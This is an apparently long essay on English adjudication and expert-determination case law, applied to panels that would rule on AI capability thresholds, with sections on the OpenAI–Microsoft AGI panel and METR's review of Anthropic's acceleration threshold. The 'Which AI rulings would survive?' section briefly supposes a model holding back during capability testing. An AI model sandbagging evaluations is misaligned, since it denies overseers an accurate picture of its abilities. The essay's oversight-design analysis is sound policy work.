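Construction lawyers call the duty to comply first and dispute the result afterwards "pay now, argue later". It depends on judges being willing to enforce a decision that may be wrong. The Technology and Construction Court's *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999) was the first judgment on the adjudication provisions of the 1996 Act. Macob had done groundworks for Morrison, the main contractor, and an adjudicator ordered Morrison to pay it about £302,000 plus tax. He could not tell what payment dates the parties had agreed, so he applied the statutory defaults, under which Morrison's notice withholding the money was too late. Morrison refused to pay, arguing that the adjudicator had not invited submissions on applying the defaults and that an invalid decision did not count as a decision.

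Mr Justice Dyson ruled for Macob 37 days after the adjudicator's decision. He reasoned that if merely alleging unfairness could suspend the duty to pay, every loser would allege it. He conceded that many people would consider the timetable unreasonably tight and likely to cause injustice, but said Parliament must have known this when it chose a provisional remedy. A decision that one party says is invalid therefore remains binding while the dispute over its validity continues. Dyson's reasoning would have covered even a procedural error serious enough to invalidate the decision, but courts now decline to enforce a decision after a serious breach of natural justice, the basic rules of a fair and unbiased hearing.

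Dyson also distinguished between orders to pay and orders to act. He said a court should rarely use an injunction, with its threat of punishment for contempt, to collect a debt. An injunction might be appropriate if an adjudicator told a party to return to the site, open up finished work or give access for an inspection. A ruling on an AI capability threshold would generally belong to this second group, because it would require the developer to do something or refrain from doing it.

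A year later the courts had to decide whether a party must obey an adjudicator who has plainly made a mistake. In the Court of Appeal case *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000), the main contractor, Bouygues, had dismissed its mechanical subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen, and each claimed money from the other. The adjudicator valued the work at £7.24 million, subtracted £647,000 for Bouygues's losses from the termination and added £387,000 for Dahl-Jensen's extra work and claims, which left about £6.98 million. Bouygues had already paid £6.77 million, so he ordered it to pay the remaining £208,000.

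But the adjudicator's total included the retention, the 5 per cent of the price that Bouygues was entitled to hold back until a later stage. Without it, Dahl-Jensen would have owed Bouygues about £141,000. Bouygues asked the adjudicator to correct the slip, and he replied that the figures reflected his intention. By the appeal, both sides accepted that the award was wrong.

The judges held that the adjudicator's decision was binding despite his error. They applied a principle from an earlier case about an expert valuer, under which an answer to the right question binds the parties even if the expert reached it in the wrong way, but an answer to the wrong question has no effect. The adjudicator had answered the question the parties gave him, which was whether Bouygues had overpaid or underpaid, but had miscalculated.

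The Court of Appeal dismissed Bouygues's appeal but suspended enforcement because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation. Any payment would have been shared among Dahl-Jensen's creditors, and Bouygues would have recovered only a fraction even if it later proved its own claim in full. Lord Justice Chadwick thought the insolvency would have been a compelling reason to refuse summary judgment if anyone had raised it before the trial judge.

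The case is often cited for the court's tolerance of error, but the suspension is just as instructive. An error in an interim ruling is tolerable as long as someone can reverse its effects later, and Dahl-Jensen's insolvency had made that unlikely. Expert determination has no second hearing, so the same mistake might stand for good unless the contract allowed a challenge for manifest error.

### How well adjudication works

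Construction firms use adjudication heavily. Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, counted 2,264 referrals to ten nominating bodies between May 2023 and April 2024, the highest annual figure since the Act took effect in 1998. The count fell to a low of 1,064 in 2010–11. The Adjudication Society worked with King's College London on the report, paid part of its cost, and still lists it as the latest in the series.

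Most adjudications slightly overrun the statutory 28 days. Among the practitioners surveyed, 16 per cent said that a typical case took no longer than that, 48 per cent said 29 to 42 days and 32 per cent said 43 to 75. They blamed delays on the complexity of the case far more often than on the conduct of the parties. The median answer put the adjudicator's total fee between £12,001 and £14,000, which is modest relative to the most common claim size of £125,000 to £500,000.

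Losing parties seldom seem to take the dispute further. Of the respondents, 52 per cent had seen no adjudicated dispute go on to court or arbitration in the past year, and another 18 per cent put the share below one in twenty. Enforcement cases also appear to be rare. Since October 2011, the Technology and Construction Court has published 219 judgments on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision, while the nominating bodies have received roughly 22,000 referrals. That is about one published judgment for every hundred referrals, although some referrals never lead to a decision and some court cases go unreported.

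Of those 219 decisions, the court enforced 77 per cent in full, 3 per cent in part and 20 per cent not at all. Objections to the adjudicator's jurisdiction succeeded most often. The 20 per cent figure can't be applied to adjudicators' decisions in general, because parties go to judgment only when they think the point is worth fighting over. Around 85 per cent of all the court's claims settle, according to Vernon, Rhodes and Benz (2026), in *Technology and Construction Court Annual Report 2024-2025 Takeaways*.

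Users are less confident that adjudicators are impartial. For the first report in the series, *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Kalisz (2022) asked practitioners other than adjudicators whether they had ever suspected an adjudicator of bias towards one party. Of the 200 who answered, 40 per cent said yes, most of them citing the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives. About 45 per cent said adjudicators rarely or never volunteer information that might suggest bias.

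The first of these figures is less serious than it sounds, because a single suspicion in a career counted as a yes and a quarter of those surveyed had taken part in more than 100 adjudications. Courts have seldom found actual or apparent bias, and 78 per cent of respondents thought adjudicators treated the parties equally always or most of the time. The finding on disclosure is harder to dismiss, because it concerns a habit and the statutory scheme requires adjudicators to declare their interests. Formal complaints offer little reassurance, since the nominating bodies upheld 12 of 47 in 2021–22 and removed nobody from their lists.

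All the survey results come from people who chose to answer. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, King's College alumni, nominating bodies and members of the Adjudication Society, and in 2024 also through social media. There were 257 respondents in 2022 and 166 in 2024, about half of them in London and the south-east of England. Many earn their living from adjudication, so they may view it more favourably than a subcontractor that lost a case and went out of business. The referral counts do not have this weakness, but they measure how often parties use adjudication, not whether the decisions are right. The Act also entitles either party to impose the process on the other.

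Evidence on dispute boards is thinner because the contracts are private, the projects are spread across many countries, and no small group of nominating bodies receives most of the referrals. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards, has long said that the great majority of disputes they hear do not go on to arbitration or court. That is plausible for a board that has followed a project from the start, but projects that pay for a standing board may already be better managed than others.

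### Why the industry accepts rough justice

The industry asked for a fast remedy because the slow ones were ruining firms. In the early 1990s a recession had driven many builders into insolvency, and a senior construction judge, John Newey, described involvement in litigation or arbitration as "at best a misfortune and at worst a catastrophe", even for the winner. Nazzini and Kalisz trace the 1996 Act to a 1994 review by Sir Michael Latham, who recommended that parties carry out an adjudicator's award immediately and, with few exceptions, save any appeal until the building was practically complete. Some contracts delayed the start of arbitration. Macob's barred it until the main works were finished unless the main contractor agreed otherwise, so a firm that had dug the foundations might wait years before it could start arguing for its money. A small subcontractor with wages to pay is better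 off getting a roughly correct sum in six weeks than waiting four years for an exact one.

The parties also have to keep working together. A dispute over one month's payment need not stop the next month's work if someone can settle it provisionally. Firms value these relationships enough to give up rights for them. One Northern Irish consultant told Nazzini and Godhe that subcontractors avoid sending the notices their contracts require for fear of losing future work.

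Above all, the disputes are almost always about money. Only 3 per cent of the practitioners surveyed in 2024 said that their typical adjudication involved no monetary claim. If an arbitrator later finds that the adjudicator awarded £200,000 too much, the winner repays it with interest, and both firms end up roughly where they should have been. The judges in Bouygues were troubled by an exception, in which the winner could no longer repay.

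With AI, that exception could become the norm. Suppose a panel wrongly decides that a model has not crossed a biological threshold, and the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone needs to run it. A better-informed panel could reverse the ruling a year later, but nobody could recall the copies or undo an attack made with their help. If the panel makes the opposite mistake, the developer loses sales and time. Those losses are at least financial, although no opposing party would have the lost revenue to give back, as Macob could have repaid Morrison. "Comply now, argue later" is therefore a much safer rule when a panel blocks a model's release than when it allows it.

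## When will a court set an expert's decision aside?

An English court will usually hold the parties to an expert's answer even if the judge thinks it wrong. Lord Denning stated the modern rule in *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), and Lord Justice Thomas quoted him in the Court of Appeal in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011). If two people agree that a valuer will fix the price of a property, and the valuer does so honestly and in good faith, the price binds them even if the valuer made a mistake, because they agreed to accept it. Under the older law, a party could avoid the result by showing that a mistake had affected it.

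Denning made an exception for fraud and collusion. Fraud is a ground for setting a determination aside even if it did not change the answer, according to *You do the maths* (2026), a review by the law firm Haynes Boone. *Expert Determination*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also lists an expert's failure to act impartially as a ground. A court can also set a determination aside if the expert departed from the instructions or had no authority to decide the matter. Manifest error is a ground only if the contract makes it one.

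### A better test that did not count

In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when an expert is told to use one method and uses a better one instead. Petrotrade sold Veba 25,000 tonnes of gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, with a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre under a test method called D1298. An independent inspector at Antwerp was to determine the quality, and the result would be final except for fraud or manifest error. The inspector measured 0.8750, just inside the limit, but used a different method, D4052.

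Both sides agreed that D4052 was more modern and more accurate than D1298, and that inspectors at Antwerp customarily used it. They also agreed that the samples would have passed under D1298 too, according to Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002). But the judges held that the D4052 result did not bind the buyer, which could still argue that the fuel was too dense.

Lord Justice Simon Brown gave the reasons in a passage quoted in a later High Court judgment, *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd*. The parties agreed to accept the result of an expert who follows their instructions, even if the expert makes a mistake, but not the result of an expert who departs from them. A material departure therefore invalidates the result whether or not it changed the answer, and every departure is material unless it obviously could have made no difference to either party. Lord Justice Dyson preferred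 to ask whether the parties would reasonably have regarded the departure as enough to invalidate the result. Lord Justice Tuckey agreed with Simon Brown, so the stricter test prevailed.

A panel judging an AI capability threshold could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a contract tells it to judge a model's cyber abilities by the model's score on ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI gave Astra. The panel suspects that the model saw the test material in training, so it builds a new set of flaws to test it on, as OpenAI did. This is better science, but under *Veba* the losing party could reject the ruling without showing that ExploitBench would have produced a different result. The ruling would be safe from this challenge only if the panel's instructions allowed it to replace a compromised test or both parties agreed to the change.

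The fuel dispute in *AIC* involved substitutions like those in *Veba*. An expert witness compared an inspection company's certificates with the specification for a cargo of petrol. For seven properties, the certificates named a different method from the one specified, and only four of the substitutes were technically equivalent. Another witness described a fifth as different but more accurate.

An expert can also depart from the instructions by leaving something out. In the Court of Appeal case *Begum v Hossain & Anor* (2015), two restaurant owners agreed that one would buy the other's shares at a fair value set by an independent valuer. The agreement gave him access to the company's books, defined to include handwritten records of takings. The seller's side sent him an accountant's report arguing that the formal accounts significantly understated the takings. He relied on the formal accounts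 because the company had used them for tax, and wrote that it was not a valuer's role to decide whether they were truthful.

The judges set the valuation aside. The valuer could have read the handwritten records and given them little weight, or hired an accountant at the parties' expense, and no court would have questioned either choice. But he could not ignore the records. The court had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Shafi v Rutherford*, reported by Mondaq (2014), where an expert valuing a share in a dental practice noticed mistakes in its accounts but wrongly thought that correcting them was not part of his job.

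### The right question and the wrong one

In *Bouygues*, the Court of Appeal applied a rule from Mr Justice Knox's judgment in *Nikko Hotels v MEPC* (1991), a rent review dispute. Under that rule, an expert's wrong answer to the right question binds the parties, but an answer to the wrong question does not. An earlier case, *Jones v Sherwood*, gave clear examples of experts who had not done what the parties asked, such as a valuer who values the wrong number of shares or shares in the wrong company.

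The distinction is harder to apply when the mistake is a legal one. In *Barclays*, Lord Neuberger imagined an expert who values the right number of shares but misreads the company's constitution and assumes that the owner needs the board's consent to sell them. One could say that the expert has valued the shares badly, or that the expert has valued different shares, with a restriction that the real ones do not carry. Lord Neuberger saw a powerful argument for letting a court correct such a mistake and thought it unsafe to treat Knox's rule as a general one. He doubted that parties would want an accountant or surveyor to make the final decision on a point of law when even arbitration legislation allows a limited appeal. Lord Justice Thomas saw force in this but left the question open because the case did not depend on it.

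Lord Neuberger relied on Lord Justice Hoffmann's earlier judgment in *Mercury Communications v Director General of Telecommunications*. Hoffmann described an expert's authority as the power to make the wrong decision, meaning one that a court would not have made, but he thought this power need not extend to the meaning of the contract. If the parties tell an expert to apply a stated principle, its words have a correct meaning, and an expert who gives them a different one may have exceeded the authority the parties gave. But if the words are merely imprecise, the parties have left the expert to judge whether the facts fit them.

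OpenAI's biological threshold contains both kinds of wording. Whether a recent biology graduate counts as a novice depends on what the company's definition means, so on Hoffmann's approach a court might correct a panel that got it wrong. How much help to a novice counts as meaningful is a matter of degree, which a court would leave to the panel.

Courts are less willing to intervene when the parties have made the expert responsible for interpreting the contract. In *Nawaz-Khan v UAP* (2026), a dispute over the price of a group of companies, the buyer argued that the price formula had only one correct meaning and that the expert had exceeded his authority by adopting another. According to Adams, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commercial Court rejected this argument because the expert could not have applied the formula without interpreting it. A contract can therefore avoid much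 of the uncertainty by stating whether the panel may decide what the threshold means.

An expert can't have the final say on the limits of their own authority, even if the contract purports to allow it. Barclays was a partner in a firm that managed hedge funds started by a former employee, Alan Burnell, and the partners disagreed about profits. Their agreement sent disputes over profit allocation to an accountant, who could also rule on his own jurisdiction. But the accountant could act only after Burnell had made an allocation, and Burnell had not made one. The Court of Appeal held that no accountant yet had authority to decide anything, and that a court always makes the final decision on an expert's jurisdiction.

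The court also declined to read the clause as generously as English courts read arbitration clauses. People who choose arbitration usually want one tribunal to decide all their disputes, whereas an expert clause typically sends only a few disputes to the expert and leaves the rest to the courts. If an AI contract allowed a referral to the expert panel only after the developer had published its own assessment, the developer might therefore be able to prevent a referral by not publishing one.

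### Errors that nobody could defend

Many contracts make a determination binding "in the absence of manifest error". Hanke (2026), in *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, cites the usual definition, an error that is "obvious or easily demonstrable without extensive investigation". The test works well enough for an arithmetic slip but is much harder to apply when the expert has reasoned through a disputed point, as the litigation over West Ham United's stadium shows.

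In 2013 E20, the public body that owns the London Stadium, agreed to let West Ham use the ground for 99 years. If the club's two main owners later sold shares at a high enough price, the club's holding company, WH Holding, would pay E20 a premium. To calculate the premium, the parties would work out the value of the whole club implied by the sale price, apply a scale of percentages to the part above £125 million, and reduce the result in line with the proportion of the club sold.

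In November 2021 a company owned by the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský bought 187 shares from the two owners and an option to buy 1,022 more from one of them. The contract explained how to value the club from a sale of shares "or" from the sale of an option, but not from a single deal that included both.

| | Shares sold | Option |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | £25.8 million | £18 million |
| Price per share | about £138,000 | about £17,600 |
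| Implied value of the whole club | £475 million | £60.5 million |
| Proportion of the club's shares | 5.4% | 29.7% |
| Premium if each is a separate transaction | £2.5 million | nothing |
| Premium on the expert's method | £2.5 million | £3.6 million |

The parties appointed a barrister, Terence Mowschenson KC, who gave his determination in February 2023. He treated the deal as one transaction and added the two values to get £535.5 million. The option's value was well below £125 million on its own, but once it was added to the value of the shares, all of it counted above that figure. This raised the premium by £12 million, reduced to £3.6 million because the option covered 29.7 per cent of the club, and WH Holding owed that further sum. The company objected that "or" made the two methods alternatives, and that adding two valuations of the whole club could not produce a third valuation.

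In January 2025 the High Court agreed. Paul Mitchell KC, sitting as a deputy judge, found that the expert had combined two mutually exclusive valuations and treated two transactions as one. He considered both errors manifest because he thought the contract was "admirably clear" and the expert mainly had to apply its words and do the sums. Bird & Bird's *Victory for West Ham* reported that E20 had to repay the £3.6 million.

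The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him on 23 February 2026, as CMS's *VAR* records. Lord Justice Phillips did not find the contract clear, and acknowledged that he might have agreed with Mitchell's interpretation had he been deciding the point himself. But the expert had an arguable basis for treating the deal as one transaction, and the rest of the expert's reasoning followed sensibly from that. Phillips held that an error is manifest only if a limited investigation shows it to be so obvious that there can be no difference of opinion about it, and if it is also obviously capable of affecting the determination.

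Each side had tried to refine the test in its own favour. E20 wanted judges to read the determination without hearing detailed argument, arguing that an error that needs explaining is not manifest. The court refused, and Hanke notes that an error can still be manifest even if there is a trial. WH Holding argued that an expert who misunderstands a mathematical formula always makes a manifest error. Phillips rejected that too, because the parties had asked the expert to resolve their dispute about the formula, not just to calculate the sum correctly.

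Mitchell and Phillips used almost the same definition of manifest error but reached opposite results. The Australian judge Michael Kirby had observed in *Natoli v Walker* that what is manifest to one judge may fail to persuade another. He thought "manifest" required "swift and easy persuasion", which at least places the burden firmly on the party attacking the expert. The High Court quoted his remarks in *Dandara South East Limited v Medway Preservation Limited & Anor* (2025).

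Challenges sometimes succeed. In *Nawaz-Khan*, the formula for the price of the companies started with a multiple of their turnover and added cash, a "claims provision" and "deferred fee income". The last two were liabilities in the accounts, £350,000 for possible negligence claims and £158,622 for deferred fees, but whoever drafted the formula seems to have assumed they were funds the companies held. The expert added both to the price, so the buyer would have paid more for the companies because of what they might owe. The Commercial Court found this irrational even on the expert's own reading of the contract and took both amounts off the price.

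*Dandara* is closer to the typical outcome. A housebuilder agreed to buy a former quarry in Kent for £8.675 million once the seller's side had practically completed the earthworks. It could withdraw if this condition was not met by 2 December 2023. A consultant signed a completion certificate on 12 November, but the housebuilder did not receive it until 6 December, three days after giving notice to withdraw. The contract defined the completion date as the date stated in the certificate. The expert decided that the condition depended on the work itself, not on the certificate, and that the consultant had issued the certificate in time anyway. He awarded the seller £2.9 million.

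The housebuilder alleged three manifest errors. The judge rejected all three without a full hearing because he thought the arguments were finely balanced, and he held that a manifest error must "spring off the page". He also held that the housebuilder was largely repeating what it had told the expert. A similar underlying dispute could easily arise with AI, because a carelessly drafted contract might leave it unclear whether a developer's duties begin when a model reaches a capability threshold or when someone certifies that it has.

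### Fairness and reasons

The duty of natural justice that binds adjudicators does not generally apply to experts. Lord Justice Thomas said in *Barclays* that experts choose their own procedure unless the parties specify one, and that unfairness which would undermine an arbitration is rarely a ground for attacking a determination. Haynes Boone adds that an expert generally need not consult the parties about independent investigations or show them the results. Brewer Consulting's *Grounds For Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2008) suggests that actual bias may be an exception.

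A panel could therefore test a model, find that it had crossed a threshold and publish its ruling without letting the developer check for a faulty set-up. The developer could prevent this with a contract term requiring the panel to share its results and wait for comments. If the panel didn't, it would be departing from its instructions. But such terms are risky because, under *Veba*, the loser can challenge a ruling over a departure without proving that it changed the outcome. Each compulsory step therefore adds a possible ground for challenge. It is safer to make a few important steps compulsory and leave the others to the panel's discretion.

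Giving reasons involves a similar trade-off. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Morgan Sindall Plc v Sawston Farms (Cambs) Ltd* (1998) that the less a valuer says, the harder the valuation is to challenge. The restaurant valuer in *Begum*, for example, gave reasons even though the agreement prohibited it, and they revealed that he had disregarded the handwritten records.

If the parties ask for reasons, judges infer that the parties meant to check those reasons for manifest errors. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors* (2025) reports that in the stadium case Mitchell looked at the determination and at documents and submissions it referred to. In *Nawaz-Khan*, the court held that an expert has to deal only with the main issues, and may do so briefly as long as the reader can see why the expert reached the decision. CMS notes that if an expert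 fails to give the reasons the contract requires, the right remedy may be an order to supply them, which leaves the determination in place.

A panel judging AI capabilities should give reasons, even though they make its decision easier to challenge. A regulator or another developer could not tell from a bare "no" how much testing the panel had relied on. Lord Neuberger also suggested that an expert deciding a disputed legal point should state what the result would have been on the other view. A panel could do the same when a threshold is ambiguous, so that a court that interpreted the threshold differently would not have to order new tests.

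### Which AI rulings would survive?

The table shows how each ground would apply to a ruling on an AI capability threshold, assuming that English law governs the contract. The examples are invented, and the outcomes are predictions based on cases about fuel, shares and buildings.

| Ground | A ruling that would probably fall | A ruling that would probably stand |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or collusion | A panel member secretly takes money from the developer to find that the model has not crossed the threshold | The panel honestly relies on a laboratory study that later proves unsound |
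| Departure from instructions | The instructions require the panel to consider the developer's internal test logs, and it leaves them unread | The panel reads the logs and gives them little weight |
| Wrong question | The panel must judge the model without its safeguards, but judges it with them | The panel judges the model without its safeguards and underestimates it |
| No authority to decide | The contract covers biological thresholds, and the panel rules on a cyber threshold | A party complains that the agreed procedure is too informal for so difficult a question |
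| Manifest error, if the contract includes it | The panel transposes a score of 36 per cent into 63 and finds a crossing because of it | The panel counts refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did for Astra, and other specialists disagree |

The most worrying rulings are in the right-hand column. Suppose a model underperforms in testing because the panel did too little elicitation or because the model held back. The panel concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, and a better test six months later shows that it had. Nobody lied, and the panel answered the question it was asked in the way it was told to. The error was also not obvious if other competent testers would have accepted the same evidence. A court would probably uphold the ruling unless the panel did less elicitation than its instructions required.

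Knowingly giving the panel a weakened model would be fraud by the developer, but most of the cases concern the expert's honesty rather than a party's. A contract should therefore provide that a determination lapses if the developer withheld or falsified material evidence.

A successful challenge can also leave the main question unanswered. In *Nawaz-Khan* the court could subtract two figures from the price, but if a court sets aside a panel's ruling on a model, no judge can say whether that model would help a novice make a weapon. Unless the contract provides for a new panel and a standstill in the meantime, the decision may pass back to the developer.

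The statutory duty to comply with a decision while challenging it does not extend to an expert's determination. In *Nawaz-Khan*, the buyer withheld payment and the sellers had to sue. A developer that considered a ruling invalid might likewise release its model and wait for the other side to go to court, by which time the release could be irreversible.

### How much review is enough?

The strongest practical argument for keeping review narrow is that litigation is slow. In *Dandara*, the expert took three months to decide. The housebuilder had already spent about six months arguing in court that the dispute should not go to an expert at all, and the challenge to the ruling took almost five months more. The stadium case ended three years after the determination, after the two courts had written 167 paragraphs on whether the error was obvious. A frontier model may be obsolete sooner than that.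 If courts reheard the technical evidence, a developer with enough money could answer every unwelcome ruling with a long lawsuit, before a judge who knows less about the subject than the panel.

There are also respectable arguments for closer scrutiny. Mitchell thought a fairly thorough examination was appropriate in the stadium case because it was the losing party's only recourse, as the contract allowed no appeal and protected the expert from being sued for mistakes. The argument is even stronger for an AI ruling, since a wrongly cleared model may do harm that no later ruling can undo.

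Denning enforced a mistaken valuation because the parties had agreed to be bound by it. The deeper problem is that members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm did not choose the panel or agree to accept its mistakes. A contract cannot take away any claims they may have of their own, but it gives them no obvious way to contest the ruling before the model's release.

Wider court review would do little to help people outside the contract, because ordinarily only the parties can challenge a determination made under it. A developer has a strong reason to sue if a panel finds that its model has crossed a threshold, but no reason to sue if the panel wrongly clears the model. The other party may be an investor or customer that also wants the release to go ahead. Giving judges more power to correct mistakes would therefore lead mainly to challenges against rulings that restrict developers,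 although wrongly clearing a model is usually more dangerous than wrongly restricting one.

It would be better to keep court review narrow and make the technical question easier to reopen. Contracts could provide that, if significant new evidence appears, a new panel may reconsider a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. They could also let someone other than the two parties request this. Judges would still deal with fraud, failure to follow instructions and excess of authority, which they are well placed to recognise. If a panel's power came from a statute, its decisions would also be subject to the courts' rules for reviewing public decisions, which do not depend on a contract.

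## What happened when outsiders were brought in to judge AI thresholds?

The closest the AI industry has come to expert determination is probably a clause in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Six months later they stopped making payments depend on it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spend eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its conclusions, but only Anthropic could decide whether it had crossed its own threshold.

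### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

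That definition suits a mission statement better than a contract because it leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether a system has to beat an average worker or the best one. Under Lord Justice Hoffmann's approach in *Mercury*, a court would probably treat much of this as imprecise wording and leave the judgement to whoever the contract authorised to make it.

The companies later adopted a financial test, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. Under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had built systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the reported wording concerned the ability to make these profits, someone would have had to forecast them, whereas an accountant could have checked profits already made. The test was also a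 poor measure of capability, because a very capable system might earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion. An "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including Azure's status as the only cloud service through which developers could reach OpenAI's models.

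OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, much as a power plant's owner and contractor want opposite results from a performance test. A neutral expert is useful in such disputes because neither side would trust the other to decide.

The published terms let the panel act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which was the main danger in a contract that rewarded OpenAI for making one. A safety threshold usually creates the opposite incentive, because a developer that admits crossing it takes on new duties. A safety panel that had to wait for a declaration might therefore never receive a case, like the accountant in *Barclays*.

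In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them, what test they would apply, what evidence they would see or whether their decision could be appealed. On 27 February 2026 the two companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement confirmed that a definition existed, but outsiders still could not tell whether it was the $100 billion test, the charter's wording or something else.

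The panel probably never met. It had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, and Willison's chronology, which runs to April 2026, contains no such declaration. The companies may have chosen members privately in advance, so it is unclear whether the panel ever existed outside the contract.

### Why the companies went back to dates

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

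| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | To the end of 2032, including models built after AGI | To the end of 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To the end of 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total |

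The terms that Willison quotes give no reason for the change, so any explanation is an inference. The companies may have concluded that nobody could apply their definition, or feared a lawsuit over a ruling worth billions. They may also have wanted payments with a fixed end date and a cap, which are much easier to value than payments a panel could end at any time. Or the panel may hardly have mattered, and one side may have given up the AGI trigger in exchange for something else, since the April agreement settled several things at once.

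The October terms suggest that the companies retreated from the expert panel because they wanted commercial certainty, rather than because the panel had failed. They were already moving towards fixed dates when they created it, having extended Microsoft's main licence to 2032 regardless of AGI and set a final date on its access to research methods. Nobody seems to have asked the experts for a decision, so the retreat is little evidence of whether they could have made a sound one.

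A date works in a commercial contract because a company can agree to one that is too early or too late if the price makes up for it. But it cannot replace a safety threshold, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not the year. Still, the research term's "whichever is first" wording shows how a date can support a panel. A safety contract could make a developer's duties begin when the panel finds that a model has crossed the threshold, or on a stated date if the panel has not ruled by then, so that the developer would no longer benefit from delay.

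### What Anthropic meant by "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had a published definition and a large body of evidence behind it, both of which the AGI panel appears to have lacked. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace its whole research staff, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that probably results from automating AI research. The argument in 2026 was about acceleration, which has four parts:

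- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The comparison is with both the rate the company would expect and the "fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, as opposed to factors such as more staff or computing power.
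- If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

"Extended" means over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms each normally triple in a year, which together make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. A developer moving at double the rate would achieve a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. At 1.9 times the baseline rate, the gain would be 9^1.9, or about 65-fold.

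Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to produce this doubling, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain. That is three years' normal progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so with no extra computing power, labour must speed up by the square of the desired acceleration. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

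Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and staff may be poor judges of their own productivity. However, an expert could not conclude from a doubling of productivity that the threshold had been crossed.

### The first reviews

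In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report was inadequate to support the company's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

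METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. A reviewer with no decision-making power can therefore correct a developer's argument, at least when the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

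Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

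Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but if the threshold is exactly two, one implies that the company fell just short and the other leaves open whether it reached the threshold. Anthropic was entitled to choose its wording, but its readers could not see the number until METR published its review in November.

In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed what it called the early warning threshold. Zinner treats this as the policy's threshold for acceleration, and reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it. "Plausible" is a much weaker claim than "more likely than not", so a panel that had to answer yes or no might have cleared the July models without disagreeing with METR.

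### Eleven weeks inside the company

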